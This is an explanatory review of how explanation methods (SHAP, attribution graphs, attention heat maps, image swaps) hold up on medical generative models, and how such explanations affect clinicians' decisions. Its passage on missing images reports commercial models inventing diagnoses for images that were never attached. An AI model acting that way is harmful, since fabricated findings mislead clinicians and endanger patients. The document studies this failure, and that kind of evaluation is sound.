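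| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word is enough, and the note has two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| One word is enough, and the note has three | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both words are necessary | 100% | 98% | 100% |

This confirms that leave-one-out can miss repeated evidence, as it did in the invented example where either drug was enough for a bleeding warning. The rules are much simpler than whatever determines a sentence in a discharge summary, but they show that KernelSHAP can find real causes in a language-based model. This makes KernelSHAP's near-random results with fluent edits harder to interpret. It may describe a model's response to missing words better than its response to replaced ones, or Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh may have run it with too few samples.

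KernelSHAP's scores still don't distinguish a rule that needs both words from one that needs either. For that, Delaunay measured interactions between pairs of words. The simplest version, for parts 1 and 2 of the input, is

$$I=f(1,2)-f(1)-f(2)+f(\emptyset).$$

For the model that needs both warfarin and aspirin to give its bleeding warning a score of 4, $I=4-0-0+0=4$. For the model where either drug is enough, $I=4-4-4+0=-4$. $I$ is positive when the parts work together and negative when each can replace the other.

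Delaunay used an averaged version of this measure and recovered the correct type of rule in every case where both words were necessary. With three interchangeable words, he recovered it in 57% of cases using probabilities and 89% using log-odds. One code word already made the model almost certain, so adding the others barely changed the probability, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. For the same reason, log-odds would probably be the better scale for a fact repeated in a medical record.

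An explanation that needed 512 altered inputs took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models. According to Delaunay, it would take between 4 and 41 minutes on Gemma4-8B if the model wrote an answer for each input. Methods such as ContextCite avoid most of this time because they only recompute the probability of an existing sentence.

### An open model in place of a closed one

A hospital that cannot see inside its vendor's model might study an open model instead and assume that the two work alike. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) call the open model a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to imitate the closed one. It is called a stand-in here to avoid confusion with LIME's kind of surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared eleven generative models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

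Their main test used BoolQ, a collection of questions about short passages that a model can answer with "true" or "false". They did not have the models write anything longer. For each of 3,270 questions, they computed the log-odds of the answer,

$$\ell=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false}).$$

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$, called the leave-one-out score. For every pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other model's values explains. The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for leave-one-out scores. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for leave-one-out scores was 0.168.

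Chlenski and colleagues summarize this by saying that models that agree on the answer often disagree on why. But the models' predictions agree partly because most models answer correctly. Suppose two models give true statements log-odds of around 4 and false ones around −4, and each adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 2. The two models' values are then uncorrelated within the true statements and within the false ones, but $r^2$ across all the statements is 0.64 because both models separate true from false. A leave-one-out score subtracts one log-odds value from another for the same statement, so this shared separation cancels out.

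Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by splitting the questions according to the correct answer.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

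Most of the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons disappears once the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal does not prove that models agree more about reasons than about answers, because two models that are both right must have log-odds with the same sign, which leaves less variation to agree on. It is safer to conclude that two models' leave-one-out scores agree only moderately. Measurement noise alone does not explain this, since repeating the measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913.

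A stand-in with moderate average accuracy can still work well in some cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap and 29% for guessing. On the remaining questions, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which it predicted well.

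A hospital doesn't need a stand-in for leave-one-out scores if its vendor supplies probabilities. A stand-in is more tempting for white-box methods such as attention, but the results are worse. Average attention agreed very closely between the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but one model's average attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in how deleting text affected another model. Attention rollout, which also follows indirect routes through the layers, did no better.

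This seems to conflict with ICE, where average attention beat random words in 24 of 28 deletion tests, but the two studies measured different things. A method can beat random words by roughly locating the relevant text, whereas Chlenski and colleagues required attention to track the size and direction of each effect. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer. A sentence that makes "false" more likely might receive as much attention as one that makes "true" more likely.

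Inside the open models, Chlenski and colleagues traced the disagreement to direction. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in a model's final internal vector when a sentence is deleted, and $v$ the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the model's output. The leave-one-out score is then

$$\Delta\ell=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z,v).$$

The models largely agreed on $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$, the size of the change (median $r^2$ of 0.843). They agreed much less on the cosine, which measures how far the change points towards one answer or the other (median $r^2$ of 0.201). Deleting a sentence therefore tends to change different models by similar amounts but push their answers in different ways. Someone who looked only at the size of the change in an open model could easily conclude that a closed model uses the sentence in the same way.

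### Replacement models and attribution graphs

None of these scores describes the steps between the prompt and the output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic try to recover those steps by building a replacement model, a surrogate that substitutes readable components for part of the original network. Unlike LIME, which imitates the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs, a replacement model imitates the network's internal activity. The researchers first applied this method to an 18-layer generative language model.

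Each layer of a language model contains a multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Its individual units are hard to interpret because each can respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce these blocks' outputs. The transcoder uses many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and later ones. People then study the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "pregnancy" or "high blood pressure".

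If $m_\ell$ is the output of the original block in layer $\ell$ at one position, the transcoder's version is a sum over the active features of that layer and earlier ones:

$$m_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}\sum_i a_{k,i}\,d_{k,i\to\ell}+e_\ell.$$

Here $a_{k,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ in layer $k$, and $d_{k,i\to\ell}$ is the vector that the feature adds to layer $\ell$. The error $e_\ell$ is whatever the features do not reproduce.

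Without the error terms, the replacement model only roughly imitates the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, the largest version has the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. If each token matched independently at that rate, the two models would agree on an entire ten-token phrase about one time in a thousand. On this evidence, a hospital could not use the replacement model instead of the original to draft summaries.

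To explain one output, the researchers therefore build a local version for that prompt. According to rakaar in *Paper of the Day*, they fix the attention patterns and normalization scaling factors at the values the original model computed. Each feature then affects later features linearly, so the researchers can calculate and add up its contributions. The result is an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the next token. Graphs from *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for the method, also include the error terms as separate nodes.

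Adding the errors makes the local version reproduce the original output exactly, but only because the errors are defined as whatever the local version would otherwise miss, like the residual in Steerling-8B. Suppose a feature for "bleeding risk" receives a total input of 2.0 in an attribution graph, with 0.9 from a "warfarin" feature, 0.3 from "aspirin" and 0.8 from errors. The graph accounts for the full 2.0, but 40% of it has no readable explanation. That 40% may contain a reason that would change a clinician's view of the output, and a display that hides small nodes or errors would make the explanation look more complete than it is.

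Fixing the attention patterns also prevents a graph from explaining why the model attended to particular words. For the emergency summary that gave the sign-out plan as the final plan, a graph could trace how the words in the sign-out line influenced the output, but not why the model drew on that line instead of the later entry.

Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that Anthropic's researchers also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial generative model. In one example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the attribution graph, features for the pregnancy and the findings led to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and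 these led to the suggested symptom, although the model had not written the diagnosis.

An ordinary feature attribution could have highlighted "30 weeks" and the blood pressure, but it could not have shown that the model represented pre-eclampsia as an intermediate step. The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model, and it suggested a different symptom. This intervention is much better evidence than the graph alone because it tests a predicted cause in the model that produced the answer. However, this is one short, textbook-like case with a single next phrase to explain. A sentence in a discharge summary depends on a far longer prompt, and each token in the sentence would need its own graph.

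Later work gives several reasons to be careful with such graphs. Madsen and colleagues object that the features found by sparse autoencoders need not cause the output. This objection also applies to transcoders, which find features in a similar way. Suppressing a feature can answer the objection for that feature, but not for the whole graph. Chlenski and colleagues point to evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find inconsistent features, and suggest that mechanisms may also transfer poorly between models. If transcoders have the same problem, two teams could publish different graphs for the same output. Both graphs might pass the available tests, since Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits in small networks reproduced the output perfectly.

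A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps that the original model performs. Suppose the original model detects warfarin in layer 3, combines it with aspirin in layer 8 and raises the probability of a bleeding warning in layer 12. Because a transcoder feature in layer 3 can write directly to layer 12, the transcoder might learn a single feature for the pair of drugs and omit the step in layer 8. It would then match the original's activity in layer 12 but misrepresent how the model got there. To rule this out, researchers would have to intervene on the layer 8 step in the original model.

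Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as only partially revealing a model's internal steps. The released tools work on models whose weights anyone can download. A hospital that uses GPT-4o could make graphs only for a substitute model, and could not directly check whether GPT-4o follows the same steps.

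## Tests on medical generative models

Several vision-language models for radiology have public weights, so researchers can test their heat maps directly. They can also check whether a heat map falls inside a radiologist's outline of the disease on an X-ray, a check that isn't available for ordinary text. In most of these tests, the model answers a question about an image, usually with yes or no, rather than drafting a report.

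The first tests were on classifiers. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines on a set of X-rays called CheXlocalize. According to *XBench* (2025), which tests models that match images with text but don't generate text, CheXlocalize exposed large gaps between the maps and the outlines, especially for small abnormalities.

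Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, extended the comparison to generative models and added a causal test. They mainly studied MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google, in its original form and in two versions trained further to answer more consistently when a question is reworded. The extra training changed 5 layers in one version and all 34 in the other. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, which specialize in radiology, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. As controls, they used two chest X-ray classifiers with GradCAM heat maps. If the classifiers' maps passed a test that the generative models' maps failed, the failure couldn't be blamed on the test being impossible.

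### Overlap with radiologists' markings

For the first test, Sadanandan and Behzadan used 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. They measured the attention from the last word of the question to each of 256 image patches, kept the tenth of patches with the most attention, and calculated how much of the box those patches covered. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037, compared with 0.042 when they shifted the box, 0.048 for random boxes of other sizes, and 0.052 for random boxes far from the finding. The area with the finding therefore got slightly less attention than areas without it. Choosing different layers did not help, and LLaVA-RAD's coverage was only 0.012.

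The second test used 643 CheXlocalize samples with exact outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried raw attention, attention rollout, attention multiplied by gradients, and Winsor-CAM, a relative of GradCAM. None of the generative models' maps had more than 22% of its total score inside the outline. The brightest point did better, falling inside the outline in up to 51% of cases for MedGemma with attention multiplied by gradients. With raw attention, Qwen3-VL's brightest point was never inside the outline.

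The 22% sounds worse than it is, because the share expected by chance depends on the size of the outline. If an outline covers 10% of a film, an even map has 10% of its score inside, so a map with 20% inside has twice the share expected by chance. The best MedGemma result was 21.4%, compared with about 15% for shuffled maps. One of the control classifiers had 20.9% of its map inside the outline and its brightest point there in 37.5% of cases, which is no better than the best MedGemma maps. Both classifiers beat shuffled maps on every measure, but the most heavily retrained MedGemma also beat shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of the ten abnormalities. The test shows that MedGemma's maps are vague, but it is weaker evidence that they are worse than a classifier's.

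Some of the vagueness in an attention map can come from how researchers draw it. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that many models' attention partly covered the marked region of a tissue image but also spread over large irrelevant areas. The researchers blurred every map before scoring it, which moves attention from the centre of a small target to the area around it. Some of the models also merge patches before they generate text, which makes their maps coarser.

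*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which developers describe their model for drafting radiology reports, argues that measures of exact overlap are wrong for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the lesion's edge. This is a fair defense of a map that covers the lower left lung when the lesion is a spot within it, but not of one that gives random boxes higher scores than the true box. A more basic problem is that an outline marks where a radiologist finds the disease, and the model may have used something else. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so a faithful map for that answer could have much of its score at the edges of the ribcage, outside the heart.

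In the same report, asking the model about a collapsed lung and then about rib fractures produces different maps of the same X-ray, each highlighting the relevant anatomy. The maps therefore depend on the question. But a model could learn from its training data to associate the words "rib fractures" with the ribs, and attend to the ribs on every X-ray whether or not a rib is broken.

### Comparison with average anatomy

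An audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heat maps from four generative models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with radiologists' markings. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) that the researchers used three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax, or air around the lung. MAIRA-2's heat maps overlapped best with the markings, followed by MedGemma's.

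The researchers also made templates that show where each disease usually appears. According to iXBT, the models' attention was no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located a finding based on the particular image only when the finding was far from its usual place.

Heat maps are easy to overrate when most test cases are typical. Suppose fluid around the lung, which usually collects at the bottom of the chest, does so in 85 of 100 patients. A program that highlighted the bottom of the chest on every X-ray, without analyzing the image, would be right 85 times. A model with 87 correct maps might look impressive without that comparison, but it would be only slightly more accurate than the program. The maps for the other 15 patients are the ones that could show whether the model's attention responds to the fluid, and they are also the ones a clinician would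 need most.

The New Indian Express reports that the maps became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. In that case, the map would partly result from the diagnosis rather than show the evidence for it.

Two radiologists also rated the heat maps, on 124 cases according to iXBT, and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, the reverse of their order by overlap score. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful than a tight one because radiologists examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. Neither ranking measures faithfulness. The overlap score compares the map with the location of the disease, and the ratings measure plausibility. A third ranking, by how well each map predicts the effect of changing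 the image, could differ from both.

### Hiding one patch at a time

Sadanandan and Behzadan's third test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. They covered each of the 256 patches of an X-ray in turn with a uniform grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The result is a map of leave-one-out scores. They then compared it with the attention map using Spearman's rank correlation,

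$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and $d_i$ is the difference between patch $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other. The value is 1 if the two maps rank the patches identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Here is an invented case with four patches and the answer "the heart is enlarged".

| Patch | Attention | Fall in preference when hidden |
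|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the heart | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Right edge of the heart | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Lower lung | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Black corner of the film | 0.40 | 0.0 |

The corner ranks first for attention and fourth for effect, so this attention map would draw a clinician to the one patch that made no difference. The left edge of the heart ranks fourth for attention and first for effect, and the other two patches have the same rank in both columns. So $\sum d_i^2 = 9+9 = 18$ and $\rho = 1-108/60 = -0.8$.

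The actual correlations on PadChest were much weaker. The last two columns give the share of each map that fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect | Effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers retrained | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
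| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan emphasize that the first four correlations are negative, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. But even at −0.168, the ranks in one map account for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks of the other. The weakness of the correlations matters more than their sign, because a clinician who knows where the attention is can infer almost nothing from it about which patches affected the answer. On VinDr-CXR, a second dataset, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were positive but still close to zero (0.053 to 0.061).

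The attention maps also err in opposite directions. For MedGemma, hiding patches inside the box mattered more than the attention map suggests, so the map understates how much the model depends on the disease. Qwen3-VL's attention was concentrated inside the box more than six times as heavily as the effect of hiding patches was. Its map would reassure a radiologist who checked it against the finding, although the answer depended mostly on other parts of the film. Sadanandan and Behzadan had to use a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory, which may account for some of that gap.

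Other attribution methods did no better. When Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the sizes of effects without their directions, Integrated Gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 on the three MedGemma versions. Attention rollout and attention multiplied by gradients had similar correlations. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the results, had correlations of about 0.01 because the models barely responded to random masking.

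That last result is also a reason to be cautious about the test. An enlarged heart can cover dozens of patches, so hiding one leaves the rest visible, just as hiding one mention of a repeated fact in a medical record leaves the others. The patch map may therefore misrepresent what the model used, particularly for large findings, and small findings can disappear within a single patch. The objection about unnatural inputs also applies to grey squares, though no other filling that Sadanandan and Behzadan tried produced a positive correlation.

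The paper tabulates no patch-hiding result for the classifiers, so we can't tell from them how much of this is due to the test. It does report a related test that restores parts of the image in order of their scores. The DenseNet classifier's map scored 0.690, and a random order scored 0.666. The difference of 0.024 was statistically reliable, but it equals the upper limit the paper gives for the generative models' effects.

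Hiding the whole marked region avoids the problem of repeated evidence and requires no heat map. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, whose attention they could not extract, and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, which could be chance. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568, and it rose to 0.692 when they blurred the region instead of covering it with grey. CheXagent's answers evidently depended on the disease in VinDr-CXR, but perhaps not in PadChest.

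Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude only that looking at these heat maps is not a reliable way to check grounding, and their results support this. They do not claim that every explanation of a vision-language model fails, or that the classifiers are clinically better.

### Models that ignore the image

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but its answers hardly depended on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite companion work in which it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. A perfect attribution method would produce a nearly blank map for such a model. But software often rescales each map so that its largest value appears bright red, however small, and a clinician would see a hotspot in a region that had almost no effect on the answer.

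A bad heat map and a model that doesn't use the image need different remedies. If MedGemma's answer depends on the heart but its attention map highlights the shoulder, the hospital can discard the map and keep the model. But a better map won't fix a model that would give the same answer for any patient.

The share of answers that stay the same without the image is an imperfect way to tell these apart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, replaced X-rays with a blank grey image and found that MedGemma-4B kept 66.4% of its answers and the larger MedGemma-27B kept 85.0%. But if 66 of 100 patients don't have the disease, a model that reads every X-ray correctly and answers "no" whenever the image is blank would keep 66 answers, even though it used every X-ray. A figure of 99.1% is harder to explain this way, but a strong tendency to answer "yes" could contribute to it, and *PSF-Med*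 marks LLaVA-RAD's results on PadChest as degenerate for that reason.

Giving the model another patient's X-ray is a better test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) kept each question fixed and replaced the image, first with one from a patient with the same correct answer, then with one from a patient with the opposite answer. A model that read every image correctly would change none of its answers after the first swap and all of them after the second. The last column of this table is the difference between the two rates of changed answers, in percentage points. It is zero for any system that always gives the same answer to a question, whatever the image.

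| System | Correct on original images | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
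| MedGemma-27B-text, no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| RAD-DINO, a classifier | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

(The differences use only cases with both swaps, so Gemma's is slightly smaller than the two rates imply, and RAD-DINO answered only the questions about whether a finding was present.)

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed with the image, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so something other than the disease was changing them. The top three generative models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when a new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. These errors include misreadings of the X-ray as well as reliance on the question.

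Accuracy alone would not have shown which of these systems relied on the images. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, outscored two models that received them. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B, because it usually answered "yes". *PSF-Med* mentions a similar result from Asadi and colleagues, in which a text-only model ranked first on a benchmark of chest X-ray questions.

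How a model responds to a missing image also depends on what the prompt says about the image. Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, an admiring profile of a researcher and so a source to use with care, describes a test of five commercial models. When the prompt falsely stated that a medical image was attached, the models filled in a diagnosis in 617 of 3,000 calls. When the prompt stated that there was no image, they gave none in 19,350 calls. In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it had no image. When shown a photograph of a cat, it usually replied that it could not answer "because there is no chest".

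A hospital can't reliably detect the problem from the models' own signals. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region the radiologist had marked than when it did not. The hospital would have to run the swaps itself, which requires only labelled X-rays and access to the model's answers.

### The same attention, different answers

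Even an accurate attention map does not show what information the model took from each place. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) compares pairs of images, one taken with contrast and one without, for which a fine-tuned medical model answered correctly from the contrast image and wrongly from the other. The model distributed its attention similarly over both images, in CT scans of the liver and in MRI scans of the brain and breast. A patch's value vector can differ between two images even when the attention weights match. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible heat map can accompany a classifier's wrong prediction.

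Attention is still relevant. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, compared the attention of eight medical vision-language models with marked regions in about 14,000 medical images. They divided the attention inside each region by the average for a region of that size, so a value of 1 means no preference. In all eight models, attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs.

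The study also corrected for patches that attract attention whatever the question is, by dividing each map by the one for a general request to describe the image. A corner of the film that gets 0.10 in both maps has a ratio of 1, while a patch of lung that rises from 0.02 in the general map to 0.06 has a ratio of 3. Raw attention maps lack this correction, which could be one reason they did so badly in *Attention Without Grounding*.

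Liu and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to regions that seemed irrelevant, without retraining, and reported better accuracy on six sets of medical questions. This is evidence that attention affects the models' answers, but not that a map of average attention shows which patches mattered for a particular patient.

An attention map that looks wrong to experts may still show accurately what the model uses. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its attention maps and found 54.3% acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease altogether, mostly because the attention was on pacemaker leads and other hardware. Very sick patients often have more hardware, so the classifier could have learned to use it as a sign of urgency, and the maps would then be faithful to a flawed classifier. This is a real possibility,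 because the system's triage decisions agreed poorly with a radiologist's in a separate check of 100 cases (a weighted kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Erasing the hardware from the images and running the classifier again would help to settle the question.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses interventions of this kind on generative models. In one example, four models correctly answered a question about an X-ray with hardware near the left shoulder. The attributions for two MedGemma models were concentrated in that area, while those for two general-purpose Gemma models were diffuse. This suggests that models can reach the same correct answer from different evidence, but the paper illustrates three cases, which are too few to show how often this happens.

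### Synthetic breast scans

When a diffusion model makes a synthetic scan, a developer is more likely to ask which real scans the model drew on, since there is no finding to locate or answer to test. Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and tried to explain its output with prototype networks. These separate networks store typical patches from the training images, called prototypes, and measure how closely parts of a new image resemble them.

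Each prototype $j$ gets an influence score $\mathrm{NIS}_j$, which depends on its similarity to the synthetic scan $x$. The influence scores add up to 1. Dey and Saikia then define the faithfulness of the explanation as

$$F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{NIS}_j(x)\,\mathrm{corr}(p_j,x),$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes and $\mathrm{corr}(p_j,x)$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a prototype and the matching part of the scan. The three networks they tried scored 0.0965, 0.1420 and 0.1534, and they conclude that the last, called EPPNet, gives the most reliable explanations.

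The formula doesn't support that conclusion. It uses only the finished image and the prototype network, so the score would be the same if a different generator had produced the same scan. The score measures resemblance, as do the similarity links between a discharge summary and a patient's record. To test whether a training scan influenced the output, a researcher could retrain the diffusion model without that scan and generate an image from the same noise. If the new image were almost identical, the scan was not needed, however closely it resembled the result. Dey and Saikia don't report such a test.

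The scale of the score is also misleading because it depends on the number of prototypes, $m$. The influences add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, so $F$ can never exceed $1/m$. Suppose two prototypes have influences of 0.7 and 0.3 and correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. The sum is 0.78 and the score is 0.39. If the network also stored eight prototypes with no influence, the explanation would be the same but the score would fall to 0.078. The three networks' scores are therefore comparable only if all three had the same number of prototypes. By this formula, EPPNet's score of 0.1534 is possible only with six or fewer prototypes.

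Dey and Saikia also plotted the noise that the diffusion model predicted at successive steps, and the outline of the breast gradually emerged. These plots come from the generator's own computation, but the model received a mask of the breast's outline as an input, so we would expect the outline to appear. Changing the mask partway through generation and seeing what moved would be more informative.

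### Simulated patient histories

Generative models of health records are easier to explain than models that generate synthetic scans, because each step produces a number that an explanation can target. The best-known is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues presented in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, and can simulate a possible future by sampling repeatedly from these rates. They trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

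One study used SHAP to estimate how much each past event contributed to a predicted rate. The scores revealed groups of diseases that tend to occur together, as well as biases the model had learned from its data. Such scores are useful for finding biases because a developer can follow up a suspicious score with other tests.

The Danish test checks the predictions, not the SHAP values. In a hypothetical example, diabetes adds 1.1 to the logarithm of a patient's predicted rate of heart attack and smoking adds 0.7, together multiplying the rate by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. Danish records can show whether patients like this one have heart attacks at the predicted rate, but not whether the model relied more on the diabetes or the smoking. Testing that requires deleting each from the history and running the model again. Even this can underestimate the model's reliance on diabetes if the history also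 includes diabetic eye disease, which indicates diabetes too.

A simulated future is harder to explain than a single rate. Suppose a patient is obese, and the model simulates a diagnosis of diabetes in year 3 and a heart attack in year 8. By the time the model predicts the heart attack, the simulated diabetes is part of its input, so an attribution method may assign most of the prediction to diabetes, even though obesity made the diabetes likely. This is the same problem as the referral to neurology that seemed to come from the word "rheumatology". To measure the full effect of obesity, a researcher would delete it from the real history, generate many new futures, and compare how often they include a heart attack with how often the original simulations do.

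## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A misleading explanation can harm a patient only if it changes what someone does. A radiologist might be misled by an attention map that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, or she might ignore it, and tests on the model alone can't show which. To find out, researchers have to give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation and compare their decisions. Most such experiments use advice from classifiers and measure diagnoses on test cases, not what happens to patients.

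### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments that measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

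A missing alert can mislead clinicians too. Ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% when they worked alone on cancers that an AI system had missed. When they used the system, their median sensitivity was 39%.

Both experiments included far more errors than a system in normal use would make, so they show that automation bias exists but not how much damage it does in practice. Accurate advice can do much more good than harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images with advice from a classifier. They corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The classifier had disagreed with the clinician's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases.

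An explanation could reduce automation bias by helping clinicians recognize wrong advice. Researchers cannot tell from overall accuracy whether it does, because an explanation that makes all advice more convincing can also raise accuracy.

### Heat maps that pointed to a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps keep a biased classifier from misleading clinicians, in a randomized trial published in *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions. Of the clinicians, 226 saw heat maps of the chest X-ray alongside the predictions, and the other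 231 saw the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from models the researchers trained to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The table shows the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
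|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Neither The Hospitalist nor Malcom and Smith report confidence intervals. A physician interviewed by The Hospitalist said the 2.2-point difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

The heat maps for the biased models were meant to be obviously wrong, highlighting features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour expected the clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. If the maps did show what the models were using, they were faithful explanations that failed to protect patients. To benefit, a clinician had to recognize that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and discount the prediction. The participants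 were non-radiologists answering a web survey, so radiologists at work might have done better.

### Heat maps that helped radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a clearer benefit. They asked 113 American radiologists, with 13.5 years of experience on average, to decide whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. Every radiologist saw a classifier's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

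| Result | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Films with lesions correctly identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
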